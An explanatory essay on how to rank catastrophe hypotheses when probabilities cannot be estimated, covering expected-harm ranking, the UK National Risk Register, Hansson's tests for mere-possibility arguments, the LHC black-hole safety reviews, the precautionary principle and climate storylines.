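# How to rank many possible catastrophes when their probabilities cannot be estimated

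## Why ranking by probability times harm breaks down

Governments, scientific bodies and AI developers keep lists of catastrophes that have never happened, such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of an ocean current, a nuclear war that starts by mistake, or an AI system that escapes human control. Each entry is a catastrophe hypothesis, a claim that a described chain of events could cause harm on a very large scale. There isn't enough money to address every entry, so someone has to decide which ones deserve attention first, even though nobody can state a credible probability for most of them.

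This sorting is called triage, after the practice in emergency medicine of sorting the injured before treating them. People can respond to a hypothesis in four ways. They can act on it, by paying now for prevention or preparation. They can research it, if a study they can afford could change the decision. They can watch it, by naming a sign that would change their minds and checking for it. Or they can set it aside and spend nothing more until somebody brings new evidence. Action, research and watching all draw on the same budget, so money spent studying volcanic winters can't be spent on vaccines.

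### Expected harm and two hypotheses

The standard rule for triage is to rank by expected harm, the probability of an event (p) multiplied by the harm it would do (H). A 1% chance of 10,000 deaths counts as 100 expected deaths. The rule puts floods, epidemics and reactor accidents on one scale, and it stops people from dismissing a danger merely because it is unlikely. The philosopher Huw Price defends that last point in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the worse a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. An agency that ignores anything below 100 expected deaths can ignore a million-death event once its probability falls under 1 in 10,000, but it can ignore a billion-death event only once the probability falls under 1 in 10 million. So the agency needs its most precise knowledge of p for the largest catastrophes, which have the fewest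 past cases to estimate from.

In an invented example, the catastrophe in Hypothesis 1 would kill a million people, and its probability is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The catastrophe in Hypothesis 2 would kill a billion, and its probability is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Expected deaths range from 100 to 10,000 for Hypothesis 1 and from 10 to 100,000 for Hypothesis 2.

| Probability taken from each range | Expected deaths, Hypothesis 1 | Expected deaths, Hypothesis 2 | Ranked first |
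|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 100 | 10 | Hypothesis 1 |
| Highest | 10,000 | 100,000 | Hypothesis 2 |
| Midpoint, counting each tenfold step equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |
| Ordinary midpoint | 5,050 | about 50,000 | Hypothesis 2 |

Every row uses the same information. The order changes only because the analyst picked different numbers from the ranges, and the ranges give no reason to prefer one number over another.

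Averaging over the ranges does not make the ranking reliable. If every tenfold step within a range is equally likely and the two probabilities are independent, expected deaths average about 2,150 for Hypothesis 1 and 10,900 for Hypothesis 2. Yet the chance that Hypothesis 2 has the higher expected harm is exactly one half. Its average is higher because of the top end of its range. Lowering the upper bound on its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million reduces the ordinary midpoint from about 50,000 expected deaths to about 500, well below that of Hypothesis 1. The choice of upper bound therefore determines the ranking, and for an event without precedent that bound is usually a guess.

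### Four states of knowledge

Ranking by expected harm works well when the probabilities are known. A motor insurer, for example, can use millions of past claims to price next year's accidents with some confidence. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for this situation and used "uncertainty" for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no probabilities to attach to them. A military standoff might end in war, settlement or stalemate, but there is no series of similar standoffs from which to calculate how likely each outcome is.

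Deep uncertainty, in which the people deciding do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities or the right model, is worse. If two groups of scientists disagree about whether an ocean current can collapse at all, they have no shared calculation that a better number could improve. Unawareness means that some relevant possibilities have not occurred to anyone. A list of catastrophes from 1900 could not have included nuclear war, because nobody yet knew that an atomic nucleus could split. Nobody can estimate p or H for a catastrophe that is missing from the list.

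The essay *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is not absolute, and correctly notes that a person can always assign a probability, if only an uninformative starting value. But for Hypotheses 1 and 2, a single number hides the choice that produced the ranking. A reader who sees only "50,000 expected deaths" cannot tell that the figure could equally have been 10.

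An imprecise probability, given as a range, at least shows the ignorance. Bradley, in a thesis at the London School of Economics, models uncertain belief as a set of probability measures. If a ranking must hold for every measure in the set, Hypotheses 1 and 2 cannot be ranked. This reflects the ignorance accurately but leaves the budget unallocated, and Bradley's conclusions about applying the framework to climate decisions are largely negative.

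### What the published estimates rest on

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, lists three obstacles to estimating probabilities robustly: some events are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and some would result from several dangers interacting. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined how researchers had tried to overcome these obstacles. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of existential hazard, where "existential" covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and major catastrophes commonly associated with either.

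They sorted the methods behind such claims into ten groups and informally judged each on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses scant evidence. Uncertainty is how well it expresses doubt and corrects for bias. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether its results help with policy and communication. Their ratings run from very low to high.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
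|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reason from general premises, such as humanity's likely place in its own history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Project past frequencies, or multiply a few steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Trace a failure back through "and" and "or" branches | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Do the same, with dependencies between the parts | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
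| Adapted large models | Reuse models of climate, epidemics or asteroids | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Take one expert's figure | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Average many experts' figures | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Count better forecasters more heavily | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Train or question experts, or let them discuss and revise | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
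| Prediction markets | Let traders bet on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Every method rates low or very low on at least one criterion, and the three strongest overall (Bayesian networks, adapted large models and enhanced solicitation) are among the hardest for a small team to use. Researchers have mostly used the easier ones. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of their sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They recommended wider use of structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting, checking and combining expert judgements.

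Researchers can also disagree widely when they use the same model. One toy model in the review estimates the chance that influenza research that makes viruses more dangerous will cause a pandemic. It derives this from the chances of two events that are easier to estimate, an infection acquired in a laboratory and a failure of biosecurity. Lipsitch and Inglesby used this model, as did Fouchier, but their answers differ by more than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of over ten million), compared with four for the range for Hypothesis 2.

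Past data also leave much uncertainty about probabilities. Suppose the true probability that an asteroid of a certain size strikes the Earth is 0.004 a year. About two times in three, a century of records will contain no strike, and an analyst who counts only strikes will then set the probability too low. Records of near misses would help, as the risk modeller Gordon Woo has argued. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love could conclude only that the probability of a severe solar storm is "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely."

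Part of the problem is how researchers use the methods. Most of the ten methods offer a way to state uncertainty, but Beard and colleagues found that authors very often did not use it. They suspect that authors worry about their reputations, because a hedged estimate looks less authoritative. Researchers also keep using weak figures after better ones appear. For example, one estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt circulates widely among existential risk researchers, although volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic and most other estimates are lower.

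The review deals with p and leaves H largely alone. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research group, took this up in a reply, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He splits the probability that an event becomes an existential catastrophe into two factors:

P(existential catastrophe) = P1 × P2, where P2 = P(S ≥ T)

P1 is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. P2 is the probability that its severity, S, reaches a threshold, T, which Baum sets at the collapse of civilisation. Estimating P1 means studying crises and launch systems, while estimating P2 means studying whether the survivors could feed and govern themselves, which requires different specialists. The threshold is also uncertain, since nobody knows how much loss a civilisation can take and still recover. If P1 is uncertain by a factor of ten and P2 by a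 factor of a hundred, the highest value of their product is a thousand times the lowest. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty because, as Beard and colleagues point out about multiplied ranges, both factors will seldom be at their extremes together.

Baum also argues that good estimates take more work than poor ones, and that only some decisions need the probability at all. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the danger from Hypothesis 1, saving between 10 and 1,000 expected lives. If the measure is worth its price at 10 lives, further work on p is wasted, but if it is worth its price only above 200, that work may be the best use of the money. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted that easier methods tend to be less rigorous, but thought that researchers could readily make them both easier and more rigorous. They also stressed that the appropriate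 kind of probability claim depends on the context.

### The official version: the UK's risk grid

Civil servants have to rank risks while this argument is unresolved. The UK government does so in its classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. It published the latest, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), in July 2026. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the method and reports 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

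For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They score the scenario's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each, then plot it on a grid. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact covers seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that officials derive the likelihood of deliberate attacks from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability.

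On such a grid, Hypothesis 2 can never outrank Hypothesis 1. Both would score 5 for impact, the top of the scale, so a billion deaths count the same as a million. If the probabilities refer to the register's assessment period, Hypothesis 2 also stays in the bottom likelihood band whatever its true probability, while Hypothesis 1 may reach the band above. The order is stable only because the grid's coarse bands leave out the thousandfold difference in harm.

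In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report that the government's assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead or with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The two-year horizon is out of date for accidents and natural hazards, which the government now assesses over five years. It keeps two years for malicious risks, reasoning that these change faster.

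The probability floor comes from an older, undated description of the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence. The description generally requires an event to have at least a 1 in 100,000 probability of happening in the next year. For attacks, credible evidence of intent, capability and vulnerability is enough instead. (The document gives the floor as 0.00001% at one point, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) The method pages of the 2026 guide don't mention a floor, and the lowest band has no stated lower limit.

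Where a flat probability floor applies, it can exclude a risk with more expected harm than one it keeps. For example, a natural event with a 1 in 200,000 chance each year of killing 30 million people in the UK would fall below the floor despite carrying 150 expected deaths a year, while an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people would be above it with only one. The result also depends on how finely assessors divide the hypotheses, since ten narrow versions of one danger may all fall below the floor when the broad version would not.

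The older method had a holding category, "risks under review", for risks that missed the thresholds. Officials could put a risk there either because they judged it too unlikely or because they had too little evidence to assess it. In triage, judging a risk too unlikely is a reason to set the hypothesis aside, while lacking evidence may be a reason to pay for research.

In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Martin Rees objected that the register's two-year horizon is too short when threats are rising year on year, and suggested planning perhaps twenty years ahead. His examples were engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. The horizon was later extended to five years, but not for deliberate attacks of either kind. In *Climate Change* (2025), an MP asked how the register took account of climate tipping points, and the minister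 Dan Jarvis replied that it focuses on acute emergencies likely within two to five years. The government analyses chronic risks, including climate change and the effects of AI, by another method.

The government does not present the register as a complete list. It uses representative scenarios to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power. A general stockpile or response team may also help in a disaster that nobody listed, and COVID-19 was a test of whether such general preparation works.

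Pandemic influenza topped the UK register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. This ranking was good, since a pandemic did come and was the gravest emergency of the period. Planners assumed that a plan for influenza would largely work for any disease that spreads easily through the air. This was reasonable, because such diseases share features with influenza, but Mengesha and colleagues report that the preparations did not account for transmission by people without symptoms.

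The estimate of harm for the alternative was also far too low. The peer who opened the debate in the House of Lords (2023) recalled official advice that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, the count was about 211,000, more than two thousand times as many. A better estimate of the probability of a pandemic would not have corrected that error or shown the need to plan for infection without symptoms. Officials had told the Lords that governments abroad regarded the UK assessment as a gold standard.

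The government has since changed its approach. Registers before 2023 based their pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness. The 2026 guide uses "disease X", an unknown pathogen, with a catastrophic impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%. In an update on its response to the Covid-19 Inquiry, the UK government (2025) promised to review the assessment's methodology, including by giving more prominence to variations on each scenario. It also began work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to examine the country's capabilities to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

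## Testing an argument that rests on a bare possibility

Officials who compile a risk register score only the scenarios that someone has already judged worth scoring. Many hypotheses come up for that judgment only as claims about what could happen. For example, someone might argue that a new technology could destroy humanity, so nobody should develop it. The philosopher Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, named this a mere possibility argument, because its conclusion rests only on the claim that an action may lead to, or be followed by, certain consequences. In the negative form, an action A can lead to an outcome B that should not happen, so nobody should do A. In the positive form, B is desirable, so somebody should do A.

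The bare possibility of harm is sometimes reason enough not to do something. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and prepares to pull the trigger for fun. Nobody has any reason to think it is loaded, but he should still heed a warning that it might be, because he loses nothing by doing so. The same argument is much weaker against research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ, because although they might prove toxic after years of use, they might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

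Anyone can construct endless arguments of this kind, since almost any action could provoke a conflict that grows into a war. People therefore tend to reason from whichever possibilities someone happens to mention, or to pick those that support a view they already hold. The full version of Hansson's remedy is a five-step procedure.

### Five steps for a plastic-eating bacterium

Suppose a company has engineered a marine bacterium that digests plastic and wants to release it into the open ocean to clean up waste. A critic warns that it could ruin the world's undersea communication cables, which have plastic sheaths. The first step is to search for other possibilities, in both directions, before reacting to this one. A search might add four:

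- Oxygen: the bacterium uses up the oxygen in seawater as it feeds, and fish suffocate across whole oceans.
- Side effect: it harms fish stocks in some way that nobody has identified.
- Rescue: it saves fish stocks by removing plastic that would have ruined them.
- War: a dispute over the release ends in a nuclear war.

The second step is scientific evaluation, which may refute a possibility or make it more specific. Simple arithmetic refutes the oxygen hypothesis. Digesting a gram of polyethylene completely takes about 3.4 grams of oxygen, and a cubic metre of surface seawater holds about 8 grams. If the dirtiest stretch of open ocean has a tenth of a gram of plastic per cubic metre, clearing it would take about 4% of the oxygen there, however fast the bacterium bred. The cable hypothesis, by contrast, could become more specific. If the bacterium wore away a tenth of a millimetre of cable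 sheath a year in a tank of seawater, the critic could describe how the damage would happen and how fast.

The scare over polywater, which Hansson recalls in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, ended at this step. Polywater was an alleged form of water that would supposedly convert all natural water into more of itself and so destroy all life. In 1969 some people proposed precautions against it, but the properties claimed for it were highly implausible chemically, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist.

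The third step consists of two symmetry tests. In the test of alternative effects, the analyst looks for an opposite effect of the same action that is no less plausible and at least as important. If the opposite effect is equally important, the original argument fails, and if it is more important, the argument favours the action. As far as anyone knows, an unidentified side effect on fish is no more plausible than a rescue, so neither should influence the decision. In the test of alternative causes, the analyst checks whether the feared outcome is just as plausible without the action. Disputes over fishing, shipping or the plastic itself could also end in nuclear war, so the possibility of war should not influence the decision either.

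The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism fails both tests. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has presented a plausible mechanism. The link remains a bare possibility, but Hansson points out that in the same sense the vaccine might protect against autism, or strawberries with ice cream might cause it.

Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, regards symmetry arguments as weak and preliminary because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. They are also easy to abuse, since a company that wants to release the bacterium can invent a benefit to offset every harm. Each benefit therefore needs the same scientific scrutiny as the harm it is supposed to offset. Once the tank test has shown that the bacterium damages cables, speculation that it might protect them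 no longer balances that finding.

In the fourth step, the analyst judges how serious the surviving hypothesis is by three criteria: novelty, lack of limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Nobody knows from experience how something new will behave. An effect without limits leaves no untouched place from which to recover, and a balanced system such as an ecosystem may not return to its earlier state after a disturbance. The bacterium is only partly new, since some natural microbes digest plastic slowly. But it reproduces, currents would carry it across the oceans, and nobody could recall it. A purified plastic-digesting enzyme would be far less worrying because it cannot reproduce.

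The last step, hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine looking back from each possible outcome and to choose the option that people could still defend given what they knew at the time. After an accident, a firm rarely argues that the harm was an acceptable part of maximising total benefit; more often it expresses regret or blames somebody else. Suppose the company could release the bacterium, use it only in sealed tanks on ships, or abandon it. If it released the bacterium and the cables failed, it would have to explain why it had ignored its own test when sealed tanks were available. If it used the tanks, it could defend a clean-up that took decades longer fairly easily. Abandoning the project would be harder to defend if plastic later ruined a fishery. On these assumptions the company should use the tanks, even though nobody has estimated the probability of a cable failing.

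### Not excluded, or positively supported

On the loosest standard, a hypothesis is possible if nobody recognises a conflict between it and existing knowledge. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, objects that this treats ignorance as possibility. He describes a six-year-old who wonders whether a neighbour of the same age has hacked into an offline Minecraft world while the computer was off. Nothing the child knows about hacking rules this out, so the standard counts it as possible. By the same standard, the less people know about a subject, the more catastrophes they have to take seriously.

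Betz requires somebody to show that the hypothesis is consistent with everything people know. He calls a possibility "verified" once researchers have shown this, and "falsified" once they have shown that it conflicts with background knowledge. People have merely stated the remaining hypotheses. Betz understands a real possibility as one that is consistent with everything anyone could know about the matter. Nobody can check that their own knowledge is complete, so in practice people can only judge whether a hypothesis is consistent with what they already know.

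In *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Katzav (2023) finds this test too demanding, because no study can check a prediction against all human knowledge. Katzav instead requires that nobody knows the hypothesis to be false, and that it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms in its field. Establishing this requires showing that something like the actual circumstances and mechanisms could bring the event about. These conditions therefore demand mechanism plausibility, the degree to which theory, observation or experiment supports each causal step.

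A hypothesis can be consistent with everything people know and still have no positive support. *Future value change* (Hopster, 2022) therefore requires a realistic possibility to have both consistency and positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. The table applies the loose standard, then those of Betz, Katzav and Hopster, to five examples.

| Hypothesis | Not known to be false | Shown to fit all existing knowledge | Shown to follow from something like known mechanisms | Positive support |
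|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polywater converts the oceans | No | No | No | No |
| An unknown laboratory chemical starts a reaction that destroys the ozone layer | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | None |
| The English sweating sickness, a Tudor epidemic of unknown cause, returns | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Precedent |
| The invented bacterium ruins undersea cables | Yes | Not shown | Yes | Mechanism |
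| A large asteroid hits the Earth within ten million years | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mechanism and precedent |

The stricter standards shorten the list, but they can exclude a real danger. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how chlorofluorocarbons, which were used in spray cans, could destroy ozone. Before then, a warning about spray cans would have had no more support than one about the unknown chemical in the table.

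How strict the standard should be therefore depends on the decision it governs. Katzav allows for possibilities that deserve attention in research but not yet in practice. In triage, positive support can serve as a yes-or-no condition that a hypothesis must meet before anyone considers it further for action. Research and monitoring need a looser condition. Climate scientists similarly ask for physical plausibility, and some AI companies ask for a plausible causal pathway. Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that possibilities may work better than probabilities in some cases, but argues that this does not justify replacing probabilities everywhere.

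### Black holes and strangelets at the collider

Some people feared that collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN particle physics laboratory near Geneva, might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Others feared that the collisions might create strangelets, hypothetical pieces of matter containing many strange quarks, which might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. These fears had very little positive support, but physicists had no complete, tested theory of gravity at such small scales with which to calculate the danger.

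Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, looked instead at collisions that had already happened. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, regularly hit the Earth with more collision energy than the LHC was designed to reach. On average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of these particles strike each square centimetre every second. Over the Earth's whole surface (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and 4.5 billion years, that makes more than 3 × 10²² collisions. About 10¹⁷ were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, which has 10,000 times the surface area, had undergone about a billion, and both bodies still exist.

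The bombardment of planets by cosmic rays provides data for the test of alternative causes. If such collisions could destroy a planet, they would have done so without the LHC. Hansson considers this bombardment a major reason why people could dismiss the fear.

But the comparison had a gap. A particle created by a cosmic ray moves fast and may fly through the Earth, while one created by two beams meeting head-on may be slow enough to stay. The Earth would stop a fast, electrically charged black hole, but perhaps not a neutral one. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore examined denser bodies. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, describes the difficulties they met. Neutron stars are extremely dense, but their magnetic fields could slow incoming cosmic rays until the collisions were weaker than the LHC's. White dwarfs are less dense and can also have strong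 fields, so not every white dwarf counts as evidence. Giddings and Mangano still concluded that the black holes posed no significant risk.

Ellis and colleagues also gave theoretical reasons to think the LHC was safe. Under general relativity, it could not make black holes; it could do so only if space had extra dimensions. Physicists expect any that did form to evaporate by Hawking radiation, though no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect this radiation directly. Even if the black holes were stable, they would grow so slowly with seven or more dimensions of space and time that the Earth would survive for billions of years. With only five or six, their gravity would have effects that astronomers could detect.

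Physicists had bounded the danger from strangelets in the same way for an earlier American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* cited the Moon, which cosmic rays have struck for billions of years, and interstellar space, where the products of cosmic-ray collisions drift into clouds that form new stars. Neither showed any sign of disaster. Ellis and colleagues added that, if strangelets exist, the LHC would make fewer of them than RHIC because its collisions have a lower net density of protons and neutrons.

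### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

The LHC review found "no basis for any conceivable threat". Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the collider as a test case for a problem with all such conclusions. A report can give only the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

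P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. In Ord and colleagues' example, the report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The first row below shows this case, and the other rows vary it.

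| Risk stated in the report | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 500 million |

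A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Because many flawed papers are never retracted, Ord and colleagues treat such rates as a lower bound on the rate of flaws, though the rate in physics may differ from that in medicine.

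They also divide soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model given that theory, and correct calculations. If the chances of these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.9%, multiplying them gives a 98.8% chance that the argument is sound and a 1.2% chance that it has a flaw. Even experts make simple mistakes. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

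Extra uncertainty could raise or lower a stated risk of 1 in 10, but it can hardly lower a risk of one in a billion, which is already close to zero. No argument is ever certain, so some doubt always remains, but a second, independent argument shrinks it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, as in the last row of the table. The LHC review partly had this structure, since the case from Hawking radiation rests on quantum theory and the case from dense stars rests mostly on observation.

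The people who made those cases were not independent, however. CERN's management commissioned the review, four of its five authors worked at CERN, and one of them, Mangano, had co-written the dense-star analysis. None of this shows an error, but such signs can help an outsider judge the chance of one. *Uncertain Risks* (2022) proposes that judges, who cannot check the physics, should consider conflicts of interest, institutional pressures and reliance on untested assumptions. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, also recommends qualitative reasoning for courts.

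The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to judge. The first and fourth rows of the table differ only in this number, yet the result in the fourth is a thousand times lower. An article in Physics World calls the appeal to "unknown unknowns" a fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as a reason to stop the collider. That criticism is fair against anyone who picks a high number without giving grounds, because that is again a mere possibility argument. But it doesn't justify the report's figure of one in a billion, which still assumes that the experts made no mistake. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) makes the same point about exact probabilities from experts in general. The absence of a disaster since the LHC began high-energy collisions in 2010 is weak evidence about the size of the risk, since even a 1 in 1,000 risk would probably have passed without harm.

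### Precaution as a rival rule

Someone who cannot rule out a threat might guard against it. *Defending the Precautionary Principle Against Three Criticisms* (Ahteensuu 2007) quotes a standard 1998 wording of the principle, which says that people should take precautionary measures when an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. People can apply this rule without estimating a probability, which they would need to calculate expected harm.

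The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. Every regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem in 2002. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the rule, the rule also forbids the remedy, since that might cause a catastrophe too. In the case of the plastic-eating bacterium, the rule would forbid releasing it because of the possible harm to cables, and would also forbid banning its release because of the possible harm to fish. Price considers a similar objection to his own principle under the name Pascal's mugging.

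Ahteensuu replies that the usual definitions of the precautionary principle do not by themselves require people both to act and not to act. The conflict appears when people also apply the principle to the precaution, and it may arise only where acting and not acting both carry unacceptable risks. Critics could answer that people can always point to a bare possibility of such a risk, so the defence depends on restricting which threats count.

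The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006 by adapting conditions from John Rawls. In his version, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above what that option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The threats they consider must also be realistic. The cable hypothesis could qualify, because sealed tanks provide most of the benefit and the tank test supports the mechanism, but the nuclear war would not. Betz notes that Sunstein argues for a weaker set of conditions, so their positions are closer than the charge of incoherence suggests.

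Daniel Steel, another philosopher, adds a requirement of proportionality with two parts. The first is consistency, which means that the version of the principle used to justify a measure must not also forbid it. If a slight suspicion of harm is enough to ban the bacterium, an equally slight suspicion that the ban is harmful is enough to forbid the ban, so the threshold must rise until only one of the two suspicions meets it. The second is efficiency, which means preferring the less costly of the measures that pass the first test. This would favor requiring sealed tanks over banning all marine biotechnology.

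These restrictions answer Manson's objection when only one option has a supported mechanism for causing catastrophe, but they help less when both options have one. For example, spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might disrupt rainfall, while not spraying might leave the world with severe warming. Both threats are realistic, and neither option guarantees a tolerable worst case.

A proportionate measure also needs a way to end. Researchers paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safeguards at a conference in February 1975. By contrast, according to Hansson, many countries kept lifetime bans on blood donation by men who have sex with men even after better HIV testing had made such bans unnecessary.

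### Survivors without an order

Suppose a science ministry starts with fifty hypotheses. It discards some because they contradict known physics and others because they are just as plausible whatever the ministry does. It rewrites a few around a specific mechanism, as with the tank test for the cables. Twelve remain, and the ministry has money to prepare for three.

The three seriousness criteria only partly rank the catastrophes. If each criterion gets a yes or a no, there are eight possible profiles. One profile clearly outranks another only if it has every yes the other has and at least one more. This leaves nine of the 28 pairs of different profiles unordered. For instance, a new danger confined to one valley cannot be clearly ranked against a familiar one that spreads worldwide. Counting the yeses would order some of these pairs, but only by assuming that the criteria matter equally.

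Ties are a bigger problem on a list of catastrophes, where many entries will meet all three criteria. An engineered pandemic and a self-reproducing organism that damages the oceans could both be new, spread without limit and disturb complex systems. Under the precautionary principle, the ministry should take proportionate measures against both, even if it could afford to act against only one.

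## Climate storylines: worst cases described without likelihoods

Climate scientists have a shortlist much like the ministry's: the shutdown of a major Atlantic current, faster loss of Antarctic ice, and warming far beyond what most models project. Known mechanisms could cause each of these, but scientists cannot agree on a probability for any of them. The main scientific assessments long described such outcomes with phrases such as "very unlikely". Many climate scientists now write storylines instead, which are self-consistent causal accounts of how an event could unfold, given without a likelihood.

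### How likelihood words hide a risk

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, assigns fixed probability ranges to its likelihood terms. "Very unlikely" means 0–10%, "extremely unlikely" 0–5% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. Sutton (2018), in *ESD Ideas*, objected that such terms give policymakers a "clear steer" to ignore an outcome, even though policymakers care about risk, which depends on the harm as well as the likelihood.

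His main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report gave 1.5–4.5°C as the likely range and called a value above 6°C very unlikely. But damage rises steeply with warming, so the unlikely values may account for much of the risk. The invented figures below fit the IPCC's ranges and assume that damage doubles with each degree of warming.

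| Climate sensitivity (typical value) | Probability | Damage | Probability × damage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5°C (1°C) | 10% | 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 1.5–4.5°C (3°C) | 70% | 4 | 2.80 | 28% |
| 4.5–6°C (5°C) | 12% | 16 | 1.92 | 19% |
| Above 6°C (7°C) | 8% | 64 | 5.12 | 52% |

The "very unlikely" row accounts for about half the expected damage. If damage grew by only 50% with each degree, that share would fall below 30%. Sutton accepts that the result depends on such assumptions, so the argument shows only that the tail may dominate the risk.

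Sutton proposed that the IPCC describe a few physically plausible high-impact scenarios and judge separately how likely each one is and how severe its effects would be if it happened. One candidate was the collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. The Fifth Assessment's summary for policymakers gave the likelihood of a collapse but little or nothing about its consequences. Sutton's version keeps the words "very unlikely" and adds that a collapse would have very large effects on the climate around the North Atlantic within decades. He doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the likelihood more precisely. He is probably right, but "very unlikely" means 0–10%, which is too coarse for ranking because it includes both 1 in 10 and 1 in a million.

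### Building a storyline

In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) went further and dropped the prior probability. Climate scientists usually estimate likelihoods from the spread of results across many climate models. But the models share errors, so if 3 models out of 30 show an ocean current collapsing, that doesn't mean the chance of collapse is 10%. Averages can also mislead. If half the models shift a storm track north and half shift it south, the average may show almost no change, a result that no model produced.

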